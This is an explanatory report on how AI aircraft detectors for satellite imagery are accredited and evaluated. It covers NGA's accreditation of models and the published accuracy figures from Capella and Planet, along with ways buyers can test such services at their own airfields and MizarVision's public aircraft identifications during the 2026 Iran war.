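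NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. On that definition, assessors mainly examine the developer's methods. They could, for example, object to a test that used images of the same airfields as the training set. MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, lists the criteria as accuracy, reliability and security compliance. NGA has not published a pass mark or a list of test conditions.

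By May 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had accredited two models, one used in its own Maven programme and one from another part of the US intelligence community. Whitworth (2025) also said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had set criteria for a model card, a short document that usually gives a model's purpose, training data and test results. A card would be a sensible place to state limits on an approval, such as restricting it to snow-free optical images taken within 25° of vertical. NGA's public statements do not mention such limits, an expiry date or grounds for withdrawing approval, though unpublished documents may.

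It is also unclear whether a retrained model needs a new accreditation. NGA's definition refers to procedures, which suggests that a new version from the same developer could keep the approval, but Whitworth counted individual models. Keeping the approval would be risky because a retrained detector can miss aircraft that the old one found. Repeating the whole process could be slow. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that in 2026 NGA invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation. If that process had to be repeated, a detector retrained for snow in December would be accredited in March.

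Whitworth wanted the accreditation process to be quick, and some of NGA's own tools would need it to be. He described GAMBLER, a system that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Unless someone accredits the training procedure in advance, these models go into use without accreditation.

The 2026 campaign ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). NGA doesn't appear to have announced how many models passed. SpaceNews reports that accreditation could give a company an advantage in competing for contracts, which implies it isn't a general requirement. According to Breaking Defense (2026), NGA has also set up a Rapid Capabilities Office, which aims to cut buying times from years to weeks and will accept more acquisition risk. If the office succeeds, NGA could buy a model well before a 90-day accreditation is complete.

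Officials still mostly report speed. In *National Security Space Programs*, NGA deputy director Markham (2026) told Congress that Maven had more than 30,000 active users and had cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Markham gave no accuracy figures and didn't mention accreditation. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped improve models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no figures either. In the older scores that Bloomberg reported, soldiers scored much higher than the software.

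### Capella's scores by size and by type

Some commercial suppliers publish more detail than NGA does. Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, reports the average precision (AP) of its aircraft detector by wingspan. AP rises from 0.79 for aircraft with wingspans of up to 15 metres to 0.97 for those over 65 metres.

Capella counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.25, half the usual threshold of 0.5. A 60-pixel square box can then be 36 pixels out of place and still be accepted, compared with 20 pixels at the usual threshold. The looser threshold is reasonable for a customer who only wants to count parked aircraft, but the scores aren't directly comparable with the AP50 figures from other tests.

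A second table from Capella Space gives scores by aircraft type, both for the test data as a whole and "by image". Capella doesn't define "by image", but it probably means the average of the individual images' scores, so that an image with two aircraft counts as much as one with fifty.

| Type | AP, all data | AP, by image |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian aeroplane | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Helicopter and other rotary-wing | 0.83 | 0.74 |
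| Fighter | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Bomber | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Medium transport or special-mission aircraft | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Heavy transport | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Medium transports, with wingspans of up to 42 metres, score only 0.54, although aircraft with wingspans between 24 and 36 metres score 0.88 in the wingspan table. The detector presumably finds most medium transports but misidentifies many, perhaps because airliners of the same size look similar on radar. Recall for the type is 52%, so the detector finds and correctly names about five in every ten.

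The gap between the two columns matters more for fighters. Suppose a detector finds 32 of 40 fighters at one large base and one of two at each of four small bases. Its recall is 75% over all 48 aircraft but 56% when averaged over the five images, one per base. The by-image score is more relevant to a customer with a small airfield. Heavy transports show the opposite pattern, so the average for all types hides both effects.

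Capella gives margins of error of 0.01 to 0.06 for the scores on all data. The tables omit the test airfields, the number of images and the method used to calculate the margins. If Capella resampled its existing test data, as Van Etten did with RarePlanes, the margins don't account for differences between the test airfields and a customer's.

### What Planet publishes about its aircraft feed

Planet's feed covers thousands of airfields a day, using images with 3.7-metre resolution. Planet reports a precision of 87% and a recall of 78%, which give an F1 of 0.82. At an airfield with 50 large aircraft, a detector with those figures would find 39 and add about six false detections.

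The figures apply only to aircraft at least 20 metres long or wide. They cover a Su-27, which is about 22 metres long, but not an F-16, which is 15 metres long. A base full of F-16s could therefore look empty in the feed even if the detector were working as advertised.

The size limit has also dropped to 20 metres. Planet's *Resources and Q&A* (2025) put it at 25 metres because results for smaller aircraft weren't reliable enough. A 20-metre aircraft spans only five or six pixels, yet the current specification gives the same F1 as before. Either a better model has made up for the harder targets, or the score comes from the earlier test. A buyer interested in aircraft between 20 and 25 metres should ask for a separate score for them.

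The feed has a single class, "aircraft", but Planet's *Aircraft Detection* advertises alerts when unusual types arrive. In the 2025 answers, Planet suggests inferring the type from an aircraft's size and whether the airfield is military or commercial. This works on most days, but it would misidentify a chartered airliner at an air base as a military transport.

Users can filter detections by confidence score, and Planet says the best cut-off depends on whether false alarms or missed aircraft matter more. Its specification doesn't give the cut-off used for the published precision and recall, so buyers can't assume that either figure holds at the cut-off they choose.

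### Testing a service at a new airfield

A buyer can use these figures to rule a service out. Planet's feed won't count light aircraft, and Capella's detector is a poor choice for recognising medium transports. The figures also show that larger aircraft are easier to find. They don't show how accurate either service will be at an airfield outside its test set, because neither company reports scores for held-out airfields.

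Planet (2026) reported 80% accuracy for the first object detection aboard one of its satellites, on an image of Alice Springs in Australia. This result is little help in judging performance elsewhere, because it covers one place on one day and "accuracy" could refer to precision, recall or something else.

Buyers could test a detection service at their own airfields before accepting it. Planet's method of labelling its training data would suit such a test. Planet pairs each routine image with a much sharper one taken within three minutes, and people mark the aircraft in the sharper image. According to Van Etten and colleagues, only about 2% of aircraft move between the two images. A buyer could order a few such pairs and count the aircraft in the sharper images by hand to check the service's results.

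Suppose the buyer marks 100 aircraft and accepts the service if it finds at least 70. A detector with a true recall of 78% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with 60% would fail about 97% of the time. A detector at 69% would pass roughly half the time, so the buyer needs to mark more aircraft if a difference that small matters. The aircraft should also be 100 different ones, rather than the same few photographed on many days.

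### Which checks are documented

NGA can test products before buying them, and even before it has a formal need for them, through free agreements called bailments. Whitworth said these take about two weeks to set up. NGA made 53 of them between 2018 and May 2025, and more than a dozen led to a contract or a research agreement. Products in the other trials may still have done well, since the agency may have had no use for them. Whitworth didn't describe the tests, so it's unclear whether they included unfamiliar airfields.

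The table separates checks with some public record of use from those that suppliers offer or that the research supports.

| Check | Documented as done | Only offered or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Test before purchase | NGA's bailments | A test at the buyer's own airfields with an agreed pass mark |
| Validation | Maxar's validation partner | A validator that the buyer chooses |
| Human review | Planet's use of sharper images to examine doubtful cases | Routine review of images from unfamiliar angles or conditions |
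| Version records | Planet's model version on every detection | A comparison of both versions on the same aircraft |
| Drift alarms | No public record for these services | Chariot's alerts |
| Retraining | Planet's updates to its training data | A fixed trigger, such as recall below an agreed level |
| Withdrawal | Maven operators switching off poor models | A written rule for when to do so |

Human review can expose the reviewer's mistakes as well as the model's. Van Etten and colleagues describe an airfield where Planet's detector seemed to miss the same aircraft repeatedly. A sharper image showed that the "aircraft" was painted on the tarmac, so the detector had been right. Oxford (2026), in *Vantor adds Google Earth AI models to Tensorglobe for secure mission support*, reports Vantor's description of a workflow in which software searches a large area roughly before a stronger model or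 a person checks the results. As with Maven's detections, checking only those results won't reveal aircraft that the first search missed.

Version records help a buyer interpret a sudden change in the aircraft count. If the count at a base rises from 40 to 46 on the day a new model version first appears in the data, the buyer should run both versions on the same image, or ask the supplier to, before concluding that six aircraft have arrived. Planet also records cloud cover, pixel size and the height of the sun for each detection. A buyer who labels a sample can use these fields to check whether accuracy drops when the winter sun is low. Snow isn't recorded, so someone would have to note it by hand.

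Planet expands its training data to reduce drift and deal with problems as they arise, but it doesn't publish what prompts an update. Vantor lets customers retrain some models on their own images, so they can choose when to retrain but are also responsible for testing the result. NGA has begun to ask for continuous model improvement in at least one purchase, a July 2026 call for software to detect changes for its maps (Vance, 2026), though that call didn't concern aircraft.

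### Aircraft identifications published during a war

Some firms publish their aircraft identifications publicly. In February 2026 the Shanghai company MizarVision posted satellite images of US forces gathering for the war with Iran and named the aircraft types. It reported seven F-22 fighters on the tarmac and four on the runway at Ovda, an Israeli air base, about a day before the war began. Iran later attacked several of the sites in MizarVision's posts, according to FlightGlobal, although it is unclear whether Iran used the images.

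FlightGlobal gives no accuracy figures for these identifications. MizarVision has no satellites and uses AI to scan commercial images, whose source it doesn't disclose. An outsider therefore can't tell which sensor took an image, which model labelled it, or whether a person checked the label. If each of the 11 labels at Ovda had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be 31%. Errors in one scene tend to be correlated, so the chance would probably be higher.

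Other analysts can check posted labels against the images, which gives some idea of how often the published identifications are right. They can't estimate recall this way, because the company chooses what to post, and an aircraft its software missed may never appear.
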